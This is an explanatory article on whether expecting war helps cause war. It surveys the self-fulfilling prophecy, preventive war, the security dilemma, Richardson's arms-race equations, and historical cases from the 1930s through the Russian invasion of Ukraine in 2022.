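# Expectations of war as a cause of war

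## What it means for an expectation to cause a war

Governments that expect an attack usually prepare for it by buying weapons, calling up reservists, or looking for allies, and they sometimes strike first. Other governments respond to these steps. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how often this leads to a war that would not have happened if the first government had expected peace.

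Suppose two neighbouring countries, Norland and Surland, have an old quarrel, but neither government plans to attack. Each keeps a small standing army and needs about ten days to call up its reservists, so whichever country starts late is vulnerable for some of those days. One summer Norland's general staff concludes that Surland is preparing for war and will soon call up its reservists, so Norland calls up its own first. Surland's staff has reached the same conclusion about Norland and calls up its reservists that evening. By morning each has pictures of the other's reservists boarding trains and can tell its parliament that it guessed right. Neither can keep several hundred thousand workers in barracks for long. If a border patrol now opens fire and the armies move, both staffs will have correctly predicted a war that their predictions helped cause.

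The American sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he wrote that it begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the new behavior then makes the false idea true. His main example is a sound bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. Depositors' predictions can therefore cause the failure they predict, unlike astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

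War is one of Merton's shorter examples. People in two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Their representatives grow estranged, and each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own. Stocks of arms, raw materials and armed men grow until the anticipation of war "helps create the actuality". The word "helps" makes the belief one cause among several. The quotation marks around "offensive" and "defensive" reflect that Norland and Surland would label the same trainload of reservists differently. The passage is only three sentences long, in an article mostly about racial prejudice in the United States, and it names no actual war. It describes a mechanism but not how often it operates.

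A year later the political scientist Harold Lasswell applied the idea to the Cold War. In *"Inevitable" War*, Lasswell (1949) suggested that believing a third world war was inevitable might well help to bring it on. He added in a footnote that people who insist that peace is inevitable can also make war more likely, if their confidence invites aggression.

The psychologist Gordon Allport went further, claiming that people must expect a war before they will fight one. His chapter, "The Role of Expectancy", appeared in *Tensions that cause wars* (1950), a volume of papers that the social psychologist Hadley Cantril edited for a group of social scientists UNESCO had convened. The group's eight members had met in Paris in 1948 to discuss the attitudes that lead to national aggression, according to a notice in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Alumni Articles* (1950).

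Allport's claim makes expectation a necessary condition of war, which is weaker than it sounds. A government planning to conquer its neighbour expects a war and will tell its people to expect one too. In that case the expectation results from the plan to conquer and is not a separate cause of the war. So the claim could be true of every war in history without showing that fear of attack caused any of them.

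A widespread expectation of war does not have to end in war. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller 1979) compiles the answers to some 200 poll questions, put to Americans from 1944 onward, about whether they expected another world war within a given number of years. One survey was under way at the end of November 1950, just as China entered the Korean War. Of the people interviewed between 24 and 27 November, 73 percent expected a world war within ten years. Of those interviewed between 28 November and 2 December, 82 percent did, and the share expecting one within two years had risen from 37 to 58 percent. No world war broke out within ten years.

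These polls show that a majority can expect a world war that does not happen. They are weak evidence of what the governments in Washington and Moscow believed, because the citizens polled did not decide whether to mobilize. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When one poll offered "a fairly good chance to avoid it" as an answer, fewer people expected a big war in the next 25 to 30 years than normally expected one within ten years.

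Mueller also found that, across 160 polls from 1947 to 1963, Americans were more likely to expect war when newspapers had reported more belligerent behaviour, Western and Soviet combined, in the preceding two months. This makes the effect of expectations harder to measure. Events drove the expectation, and if they also made war more likely, expectation and danger would rise and fall together even if the expectation had no effect.

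### Right, self-fulfilling or self-defeating

A forecast of war can stand in three relations to the war it foretells, and Norland's case can illustrate each of them.

In one history, Surland's cabinet decided in the spring to invade Norland. Norland's staff noticed, forecast an invasion, and called up the reservists. Surland invaded on the planned date. The forecast was right and did not affect whether war came, though it may have greatly affected who won.

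In another case, Surland had no plan to attack. It called up its reservists only because it expected Norland to do so, and the two armies then blundered into a fight. Here the forecast helped cause the war. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, but governments seldom hold such definite beliefs. They think an attack is fairly likely, or more likely than last year. A looser definition, in which a forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people acted on it, fits them better.

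In another possible history, Surland did plan to invade but cancelled when it saw Norland's ranks fill up. The forecast of war failed because Norland acted on it in time. Merton mentions this kind of self-defeating forecast in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy". The staff who made the forecast are then in an awkward position, because the reservists have lost a month's work, no enemy has appeared, and the opposition can call it a false alarm.

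The forecast might simply have been wrong, which is a fourth possibility. The table sorts all four by whether war came and whether it would have come if nobody had acted on the forecast.

| If nobody had acted on the forecast | War came | No war came |
|---|---|---|
| War would have come | The forecast was right and changed nothing | The steps averted the war |
| No war would have come | The steps helped to bring the war about | The forecast was wrong |

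An observer can see whether a war was expected and whether it happened, but not what would have happened under a different expectation. After a war, the staff that predicted it will point to the war as proof. Merton writes that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates "a reign of error" because the prophet cites the course of events to show that he was right from the beginning. After a peace, the staff will credit its own vigilance and its critics will say that there was never any danger, and the peace is consistent with both claims.

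Suppose the chance of war that summer was 10 percent if neither country called up reservists and 40 percent once both had. A forecaster in Norland who announced 40 percent would be accurate. Suppose also that the call-ups never prevented a war that would otherwise have happened. Then, if war came, there would be a one in four chance that it would have come anyway and a three in four chance that it would not have come without the call-ups. Calculating this requires the 10 percent figure, which describes a summer that did not happen, and even a long record of accurate forecasts would not provide it.

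### Attacking because an attack seems to be coming

In the Norland story, the war results from two sets of precautions. An expectation can also cause a war more directly, when a government attacks because it expects to be attacked. A government starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive war because it believes the balance of power will be worse for it later.

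Preemption and prevention differ partly in motive. The political scientist Jack Levy explains that preemption aims to gain the advantage of moving first, whereas prevention aims to stop an adverse shift in power. In *Preventive War*, he writes that preemptors do not want the war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war now because they fear a worse one later, reasoning he sums up as "better now than later".

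A preventive war therefore rests on a longer forecast, that the other state will grow stronger and will use its strength. Levy expects the motive to be strongest when the coming shift in power looks large, permanent and fast, and when leaders think the rising state will exploit it by war or threats. He gives the example of Israel after Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955. Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of war was inevitable, and they failed to get arms from France or the United States. Both strengthened the case for attacking, and Israel went to war in the Sinai in 1956. But many declining states have not attacked. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union, or later China, from acquiring nuclear weapons.

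The two kinds of belief also differ in how well anyone can check them afterwards. Once the archives open, an army's orders, ammunition trains and troop positions can often show whether it was about to march the next week. After a preventive war, no one can find out whether the army would have marched in five years, because the war changed what happened in those years. An essay from the Carnegie Council objects to preventive war on related grounds, arguing that it assumes a conflict is bound to come when governments can almost never know that with enough certainty. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

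Levy also objects to the label "preventive war" because it builds the cause into the name of the event, as if the motive had been enough to produce it. He says he can think of no actual case in which it was. The motive may have been necessary in some wars, such as the Sinai war, but other things were necessary too. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, or of preventive war as a strategy, and to leave open how much it explains. The same caution suits any claim that fear of war caused a war.

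### What a causal claim has to show

For the claim that an expectation caused a particular war, four things have to hold:

1. A belief: some government thought an attack likely.
2. An action taken because of that belief, such as arming, mobilizing or striking.
3. A reaction by the other side to that action.
4. A war that would not otherwise have come, or would not have come then.

It is often hard to establish that leaders believed war was coming. Speeches are poor evidence, since attackers routinely describe their wars as preventive or preemptive. According to the Carnegie Council essay, they also believe what they are saying, with few exceptions. Sincere fear is therefore so common among governments at war that finding it in one government's records does little to distinguish that war from others.

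An expectation of war causes a war only if a government acts because of it, and governments have other reasons for acting. They arm to please a domestic industry or to back up a demand. They also conceal their reasons. Levy notes that a government that wants a preventive war may prefer to provoke its adversary into moving first, so that the adversary is blamed. Anyone who judges such a crisis by which army moved first will mistake the provoked side for the aggressor.

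The reaction can be judged only from the other side's records, because Surland may have had its own reasons for calling up its reservists and would have done so even if Norland had stayed quiet. Popular versions of the argument tend to skip this step. Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* raises the worry that leaders who see a world full of enemies will keep their nations fearful, distrustful and heavily armed. That may well be so, but a heavily armed neighbour might make the other side back down, or might not change its plans. When a government attacks without taking precautions first, the only reaction left to consider is the victim's decision to fight back, and the argument depends mainly on whether the victim had been going to attack.

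No document records whether a war would have happened without the expectation of it. Historians can only approach the question indirectly, by asking what each side had decided before it began to expect war, or by comparing the crisis with similar ones in which somebody held back.

The field is divided among four views, which differ mainly over which of these links usually hold. According to the spiral model, fear of war grows because each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds to them. According to the deterrence model, most wars come from hostile aims, when an aggressor doubts that others will resist. An essay in The Wilson Quarterly takes a similar view, tracing wars to statesmen's calculations of advantage and risk. Some game theorists hold that an expectation of attack starts a war by itself only when the advantage of striking first exceeds the costs of fighting,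 a condition that Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* calls rare. Advocates of confidence-building measures, such as agreed inspections or notice of military exercises, hold that governments can correct a false expectation of attack before anyone acts on it.

Someone could hold more than one of these at once. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in teaching notes for a course on the causes of war, lists both exaggerating and underestimating another state's hostility as errors that can lead to war. But he also remarks, in *What Were They Thinking?* (2018), that states which do not know they are in danger may refrain from wars they would have started had they known.

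## The view that fear of war feeds on itself

The spiral model took shape around 1950, when two scholars described much the same predicament. One was the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, who published a lecture he gave on it at the University of Notre Dame as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He wrote that during a war each side sees only the enemy's sins, and that historians find only long afterwards that both sides were half right. He thought some situations are almost certain to end in conflict even when the people in them are no greedier or more wilful than usual.

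Butterfield called the condition "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described how people would live with no authority above them. In *History and Human Relations* (1951) he explained why the fear is hard to escape. A government knows that it wants only safety, but forgets that its neighbour cannot see its intentions. The neighbour's alarm then seems unreasonable or a pretext.

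John Herz, a German-born political scientist, gave the predicament its usual name, the security dilemma. Groups with no authority above them worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion. But Herz thought adversaries could come to understand each other's fears.

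Most later work starts from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who developed these ideas into the spiral model and contrasted it with the deterrence model in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, two British scholars of the subject, recall in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022) that Jervis told them he regarded the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing. Charles Glaser separates them slightly in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. He calls the dilemma the "rational foundation" of the spiral model because the dilemma explains why governments that want only security might reasonably compete.

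### One turn of the spiral

Suppose again that neither Norland nor Surland plans to attack, and that a river forms their border. Norland's government cannot be sure that Surland is peaceful. Even if it trusts the present cabinet there, it cannot know what the next one will intend. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) counts this among the basic difficulties of international politics, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

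Norland therefore buys bridging equipment as a precaution, so that if Surland invades, Norland's army can cross the river and cut the invaders' supply lines. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) gives the examples of governments putting their forces on alert or looking for new allies. Few military precautions are as harmless as bars on a house's windows, which, as Jervis remarks, worry only burglars.

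Surland's staff sees that the bridges would serve an invasion equally well, and it doesn't know why Norland bought them. A prudent staff plans for an invasion, so Surland moves artillery up to its own bank, within range of Norland's towns.

Norland's leaders now have to explain the artillery. They know that the bridges were a precaution, and they assume that Surland's leaders know it too. They conclude that Surland had nothing to fear and must have moved the guns for some other reason, most obviously to attack. Norland orders more bridges, and guns of its own. Jervis traces the mistake to two linked failures. Norland does not see that its arms frighten Surland, so it does not see that Surland may have armed out of fear. A government that makes both mistakes will take its neighbour's protests as evidence of hostile intent.

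American leaders reasoned like this about NATO in 1949. At a Senate hearing, Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that complained should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By the 1970s, Jervis writes, most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack.

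Each turn leaves more weapons at the river and each staff more convinced that the other is hostile, although neither government's aims have changed. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) reports that Butterfield thought this led even states anxious to avoid a war to believe that it is inevitable. Jervis warned that in the last stages of a deep conflict, leaders who believe this may see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

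A spiral can occur without any misreading. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* criticises Jervis's 1976 book for never spelling out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three mechanisms. In the kind he calls a tragedy, a government knows that its precautions threaten its neighbour and expects a hostile reply, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls the other two kinds blunders. In one, a government believes that threats make others give way, and it meets each failure with a bigger threat. In the other, it does not realise whose interests it is injuring. In 1950, for example, American forces approached the Yalu river without grasping that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away.

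The distinction matters for stopping a spiral. A government that overestimates how well threats work can learn that they often provoke resistance, and one that does not know it is feared can study how it looks to the other side. Neither lesson helps with a government that understands the situation and arms anyway.

### Why some spirals turn faster than others

If fear always fed on itself in this way, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" His answer begins with a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to anything else, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit had better catch a rabbit himself, or he will go hungry.

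The British army applied the same reasoning in a 1903 memorandum on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built a line there, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The army still preferred this to letting Russia build alone, so it favoured the railway. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

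Hunters and governments both choose not to cooperate because they fear being the only one who does. The strength of that fear depends on how much they would lose, so a less vulnerable state can wait to see whether an ambiguous move is a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would have time to act once an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria was more vulnerable, since it had strong powers on several sides and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

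Jervis's account otherwise depends mostly on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell weapons and postures meant for attack from those meant for defence. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

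| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection. | The security dilemma operates, but peaceful states can often all be reasonably safe. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

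If Norland had built forts on its bank instead of buying bridges, Surland would have had little to misread, because forts can't be moved across a river. And if guns firing from prepared positions could stop any crossing, Surland could have responded to the bridges fairly calmly by adding a few guns of its own. Jervis argues that under those conditions each reply is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the arms race settles down.

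Jervis thinks that most periods of history belong in the upper right of the table. Defending has usually been easier than attacking, but armies that defend fortifications can generally also advance. Europe before 1914 looks more like the upper left, because its leaders wrongly believed that the attacker had a large advantage. Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. He admits that his theory cannot easily explain how those powers got through several earlier crises without a war.

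Leaders' beliefs about weapons can matter as much as the weapons themselves. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, which a surprise attack might have destroyed on the ground. Jervis suggests that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Submarine-launched missiles later offered a way to reduce that pressure. They are poorly suited to destroying other submarines, so either side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

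The scheme is harder to apply to a crisis as it happens. Experts misjudged the balance between offence and defence before both world wars. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, early analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage. Later studies cast doubt on that, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to give a firm judgment.

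### Richardson's arithmetic

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, had already written equations for the kind of race that Jervis describes. Let *x* be Norland's stock of arms and *y* Surland's. The stocks change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Norland adds arms in proportion to Surland's stock, at the reaction rate *k*. Because arms are a burden, it also sheds them in proportion to its own stock, at the fatigue rate *a*. The grievance term *g* stands for whatever would make Norland arm even if Surland had no weapons. The corresponding terms for Surland are *l*, *b* and *h*. The stocks level off if the product of the fatigue rates exceeds the product of the reaction rates (ab > kl). Otherwise they grow without limit.

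If two countries each have a grievance of 10, a fatigue rate of 0.5 and a reaction rate of 0.4, and both start with no arms, each acquires 10 units in the first year. In the second year, each adds 10 more for grievance and 4 in reaction to its neighbour, and sheds 5 because of the burden, which brings it to 19. Each yearly increase is a tenth smaller than the one before. After twenty years each country has about 88 units, and the stocks eventually level off at 100, where each country adds 50 units a year and sheds 50.

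If the reaction rate rises to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the second-year stock is only slightly higher, at 21 instead of 19. But every yearly increase is now a tenth larger than the one before. After twenty years each country has more than 570 units, and there is no level at which the race stops. The product of the reaction rates has risen from 0.16 to 0.36, above the product of the fatigue rates, which is 0.25 in both cases.

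A stronger grievance raises the level at which the race settles but does not change whether it settles. At a reaction rate of 0.4, a grievance of 20 moves the resting point from 100 to 200. A single false alarm can start a lasting race if the reaction rate is high enough. If both grievances are zero and Norland buys 10 units after a mistaken report, both stocks eventually shrink back to nothing at a reaction rate of 0.4. At a rate of 0.6, the race continues even after the mistake is corrected.

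This is the line Jervis drew between his two kinds of world. If Surland permanently adds 100 units, Norland eventually adds 80 at the lower reaction rate and 120 at the higher one. Jervis says Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, when leaders thought the offence had the advantage and military budgets responded sharply to each other.

The fit of Richardson's equations rests on very little data. His best-known test used the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913, which yield only four yearly increases, and four points can lie near a straight line for many reasons. The equations also leave out decisions, and Richardson presented them as a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think. They describe how stocks of arms grow, but they do not explain how that growth leads to war.

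### The missile gap

The American forecast of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union fed a build-up. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by mid-1959 at the latest. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reinforced the forecast by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

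Satellite photographs then showed that the forecast was too high. An estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was lower still. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes, and it later deployed 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union began a large build-up in the 1960s, reaching the hundreds of missiles that American analysts had predicted several years later than they had expected, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

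Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, came close to describing this as a spiral in a 1967 speech. He said that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately, and that each side's build-up had provoked reactions from the other.

The timing complicates his account, because Kennedy's administration set the size of the Minuteman force after its own intelligence had withdrawn the forecast of a missile gap. Fear of a gap therefore cannot fully explain the size of the force. Campaign promises and pressure from the Air Force also pushed the number up. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis allows that a state may be reacting more to its own politics than to anything abroad, and that its leaders may cite the foreign threat without noticing that they are rationalizing.

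Soviet motives are no easier to interpret. Khrushchev boasted to gain leverage, so American analysts were not simply mistaking a precaution for a threat. Jervis believes that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 largely to put pressure on the United States over Berlin. That makes it less clear that the missiles continued the spiral as an inexpensive response to American superiority. The case, which did not end in war, gives good evidence that an expectation led to arming but weaker evidence that the arming produced the Soviet reply.

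### Learning to be enemies

In Jervis's account, Norland and Surland know what they want but are wrong about each other. Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, argued that the relationship between states also shapes what they want. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he denied that states must distrust one another just because no government stands above them. In his view, two states that meet for the first time have no reason to assume the worst. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many rounds each learns what kind of state the other is and what kind it is itself. If the gestures are threatening, the two states learn to treat each other as enemies.

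Wendt's evidence is that identical weapons alarm some governments and not others. British missiles meant something different to the United States from Soviet missiles, though both could have destroyed American cities. Jervis had similarly noticed that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. E-International Relations' *Fear in International Politics* discusses Wendt's later scheme, in which states can regard each other as enemies, rivals or friends, and notes that fear differs between these roles.

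On this view, a false expectation of attack can do more lasting damage than Jervis allowed. If Surland has only misread the bridges, better information should calm it. But if ten years at the river have taught its officers and voters to think of Norland as the national enemy, and its schoolbooks now present Norland that way, publishing the minutes of Norland's meeting will not undo that. Wendt also thought states could unlearn what they had learned, though slowly. He conceded that a single predatory state can force its neighbours into power politics, so he does not attribute every rivalry to fear.

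### Could peaceful states signal their way out?

Glaser and another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, raised a difficulty for this account. If both states want only security, each has a strong interest in proving it. It can do so with a costly signal, a step that a peaceful state is willing to take but a greedy one would be very reluctant to take. Two peaceful states should then recognise each other as peaceful, and the spiral of fear should stop. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd concluded that states that want only security seldom fight each other, and that when states do fight, at least one of them usually wants more.

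The argument works well in the river example. Suppose Surland thinks there is an even chance that Norland is greedy, and Norland then scraps its bridges. Assume that a peaceful Norland would always be willing to do this, while a greedy one, which needs the bridges to invade, would do it one time in ten. Surland should now put the chance that Norland is greedy at one in eleven. If Norland had only declared its love of peace, Surland should not have changed its estimate, because a greedy Norland would have declared the same thing.

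Mikhail Gorbachev sent signals of this kind at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault troops and river-crossing equipment. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed these forces, and Western governments found the cuts far more persuasive than earlier Soviet talk of peace.

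A defender of the spiral model can reply that this signal came some forty years into the confrontation, and that several obstacles would have delayed it. Governments that think their peaceful aims are obvious see no need to prove them. Acheson, for example, was not looking for ways to reassure Moscow in 1949. A government that is sure of its neighbour's hostility can also dismiss a concession as weakness or a trick. And even a convincing signal is evidence only of the present government's intentions.

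The deeper problem is the risk involved in making a convincing gesture. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But a greedy state can safely take small steps too, so they are weak evidence that it is peaceful. A step large enough to be convincing may leave a peaceful state exposed if it has misjudged its neighbour. How exposed it is depends on Jervis's two variables. Where defence is strong and looks different from offence, Norland can scrap its bridges, keep its forts and lose almost nothing. The spiral is fastest where attack is easy and the same weapons serve both purposes, because Norland dare not make a convincing gesture there.

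Some states' demands for security are also incompatible, so honest signals would only confirm the danger. Japanese leaders in the 1930s expected a war with the West and wanted Japan to be economically self-sufficient when it came. That required control of raw materials in China and Southeast Asia, which Britain and the United States were unwilling to allow. Jervis writes that even in retrospect it is hard to think of anything that would have made Japan secure or changed its leaders' minds about the war they expected.

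## The view that hostile aims, not fear, cause most wars

Japan's leaders in the 1930s wanted conquests partly to feel safe. Hitler's aims went far beyond safety, and Jervis accepts that Hitler's drive to expand was too strong for any concession to stop. The Poles who expected a German attack in 1939 were right, and according to the deterrence model their case was typical. In that model, governments usually expect an attack because another government has aims that threaten them, and war comes when the hostile government doubts that anyone will resist.

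Misperception plays a part in this account too. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, traces these wars to two successive errors. First, a threatened government makes concessions, expecting them to satisfy the other side, which instead concludes that its threats worked and demands more. Then, when the threatened government finally decides to fight and says so, the other side no longer believes it and goes too far.

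### Appeasement in the 1930s

Both errors appear in the years before the Second World War. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed by treaty to keep demilitarized, and France and Britain did nothing to stop him. He annexed Austria two years later. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let him take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, which he had called his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 he occupied Prague.

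Britain then promised to defend Poland. In August Hitler told his generals that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. He invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

British politicians drew different conclusions from the same events. In the collection of tributes to Jervis that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo note that Churchill warned of the danger soon after Hitler took power, whereas Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. A believer in deterrence would see this six-year delay as the serious mistake, because Germany was much weaker in 1936 than in 1939, and a government that shared Churchill's expectation could have acted when it was easier to do so.

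The 1930s are better evidence that hostile aims cause wars than that threats prevent them. Hitler wanted to fight Czechoslovakia in 1938 and complained afterwards that the Munich agreement had cheated him of his war. If his opponents had stood firm that autumn, war might have come a year earlier, perhaps on better terms for them. Jervis notes that people who favour a belligerent policy often argue that it can lead to war only if the other side wants war anyway. That was true of Hitler, but Jervis thinks the argument deserves suspicion because so many governments have used it to justify themselves.

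### The warnings of 1973 and 2022

Israel was poorly prepared for war in October 1973 because its military intelligence thought war unlikely, even as Egypt and Syria massed troops on its borders. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. His officers took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September, and in the first days of October the families of Soviet advisers hurriedly left Egypt and Syria. Zeira still thought war unlikely. Late on 5 October an Egyptian informant told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day. Egypt and Syria attacked at two in the afternoon, before most Israeli reservists had reached the front,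 and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

A false alarm had made this mistake easier. In the spring, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, had feared an attack and called up some reservists at considerable expense. No attack came, so Zeira, who had doubted the danger, seemed to have been right. Historians disagree about whether Egypt postponed an attack that spring or had never planned one. If Egypt did postpone it, Elazar may have lost credibility for a forecast that was wrong only because he acted on it.

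Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967, not because they feared that Israel was about to strike. This supports the deterrence model, but President Anwar Sadat of Egypt knew that Israel was stronger and would fight back. He planned a limited advance across the Suez Canal to break a diplomatic deadlock, and in 1971 he had offered a peace agreement in return for Israeli withdrawal. Better intelligence would have saved many Israeli lives, but an Israeli concession might have prevented the war.

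The American government accurately warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. In November 2021 President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to say that Washington knew Russia was preparing to invade. In early December American officials told reporters that Russia's plans involved up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to attack, and Russia invaded on 24 February. French and German officials had seen the same troops but doubted that Putin would accept such heavy losses. President Zelensky of Ukraine had complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and his government called up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion.

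The American warnings seem unlikely to have caused this war, because Russian forces had been gathering near Ukraine since spring 2021, months before the warnings began, and Ukraine did very little that Russia could have mistaken for preparations to attack. Putin also seems to have made the error that the deterrence model predicts. Casler and Yarhi-Milo, in the collection introduced by Gavin, report that analysts attributed Russia's early battlefield failures partly to his misjudgment of how likely Ukrainians were to resist.

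Critics of NATO's expansion answer that the spiral began earlier, when the alliance declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. On the morning of the invasion, Putin said that a clash was only a matter of time, which is how governments justify preventive wars. But Ukraine was nowhere near joining NATO in 2022, and Putin had published an essay the previous summer claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia responded far more mildly when Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined the alliance in 2023. Fear of NATO may have been one of Putin's motives, but it cannot easily explain why he tried to take Kyiv.

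These cases cannot show that most wars start this way, because in each one the attacker clearly meant to attack. *Jervis War and Misperception*, a set of study notes on one of Jervis's articles, makes the related point that scholars prefer studying wars to studying peace. They therefore know little about how accurately governments see each other when no war comes.

### Schweller's objection

The American political scientist Randall Schweller thinks the spiral model has a logical flaw that historical cases cannot fix. In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", he asked what states would be afraid of if all of them wanted only security, since none would be an aggressor. Surland's staff worries about Norland's bridges because it knows of armies that crossed rivers to conquer the other side. If everyone knew that no government had ever done this, the staff would see the bridges as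 ordinary public works. On this view fear results from greed, and a theory that leaves out greedy states cannot explain why the others arm.

A defender of the spiral model can accept much of this. Surland can fear a neighbour that only might be greedy. If one government in twenty is a predator and nobody can tell which, the other nineteen will all take precautions, and two of them may frighten each other into war. Schweller is then right that the fear began with predators, but the states that fight may both be peaceful. The disagreement is about how well peaceful states can identify one another, the question Glaser and Kydd raised about costly signals.

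Schweller returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010), a reply to a critic. The dispute is still open. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, treats how often great powers are caught in the dilemma as one of the remaining questions.

### Jervis on the Cold War

Jervis had spent much of his career explaining the security dilemma, and many readers assumed that he saw the Cold War as the main example. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) concludes that it was not one. The historian Francis Gavin read the paper three or four times before he realised this, and he recalls that it "stunned" him.

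Jervis reasoned that if the Cold War had been a security dilemma, both governments would have cared mainly about defending themselves, regretted the conflict and looked for ways to reduce it. Neither would have expanded when it had the chance unless it thought its safety required it. Behaviour alone could not show whether this was so, because fear and greed can lead to the same hostile act. If it could, he remarked, governments would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. He therefore turned to the archives that had opened since the Soviet collapse.

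Stalin was not satisfied with the status quo. He pressed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey, and he authorised North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He held back mainly where he expected strong Western opposition. Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American reporter in 1946 that Western concessions would only lead to further demands. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, so a friendly West would have been a problem for him. His successors had less hope that communism would spread in Western Europe, but they could not accept a permanent status quo because they still believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along.

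The American case is less clear-cut. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945, which fits the spiral model. But they did not believe that Moscow would leave it that way, so they tried to weaken Soviet influence wherever they could, and the effects looked just like those of expansion. Jervis writes that fear "motivated the United States to seek gains". He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but no available arrangement would make them feel safe.

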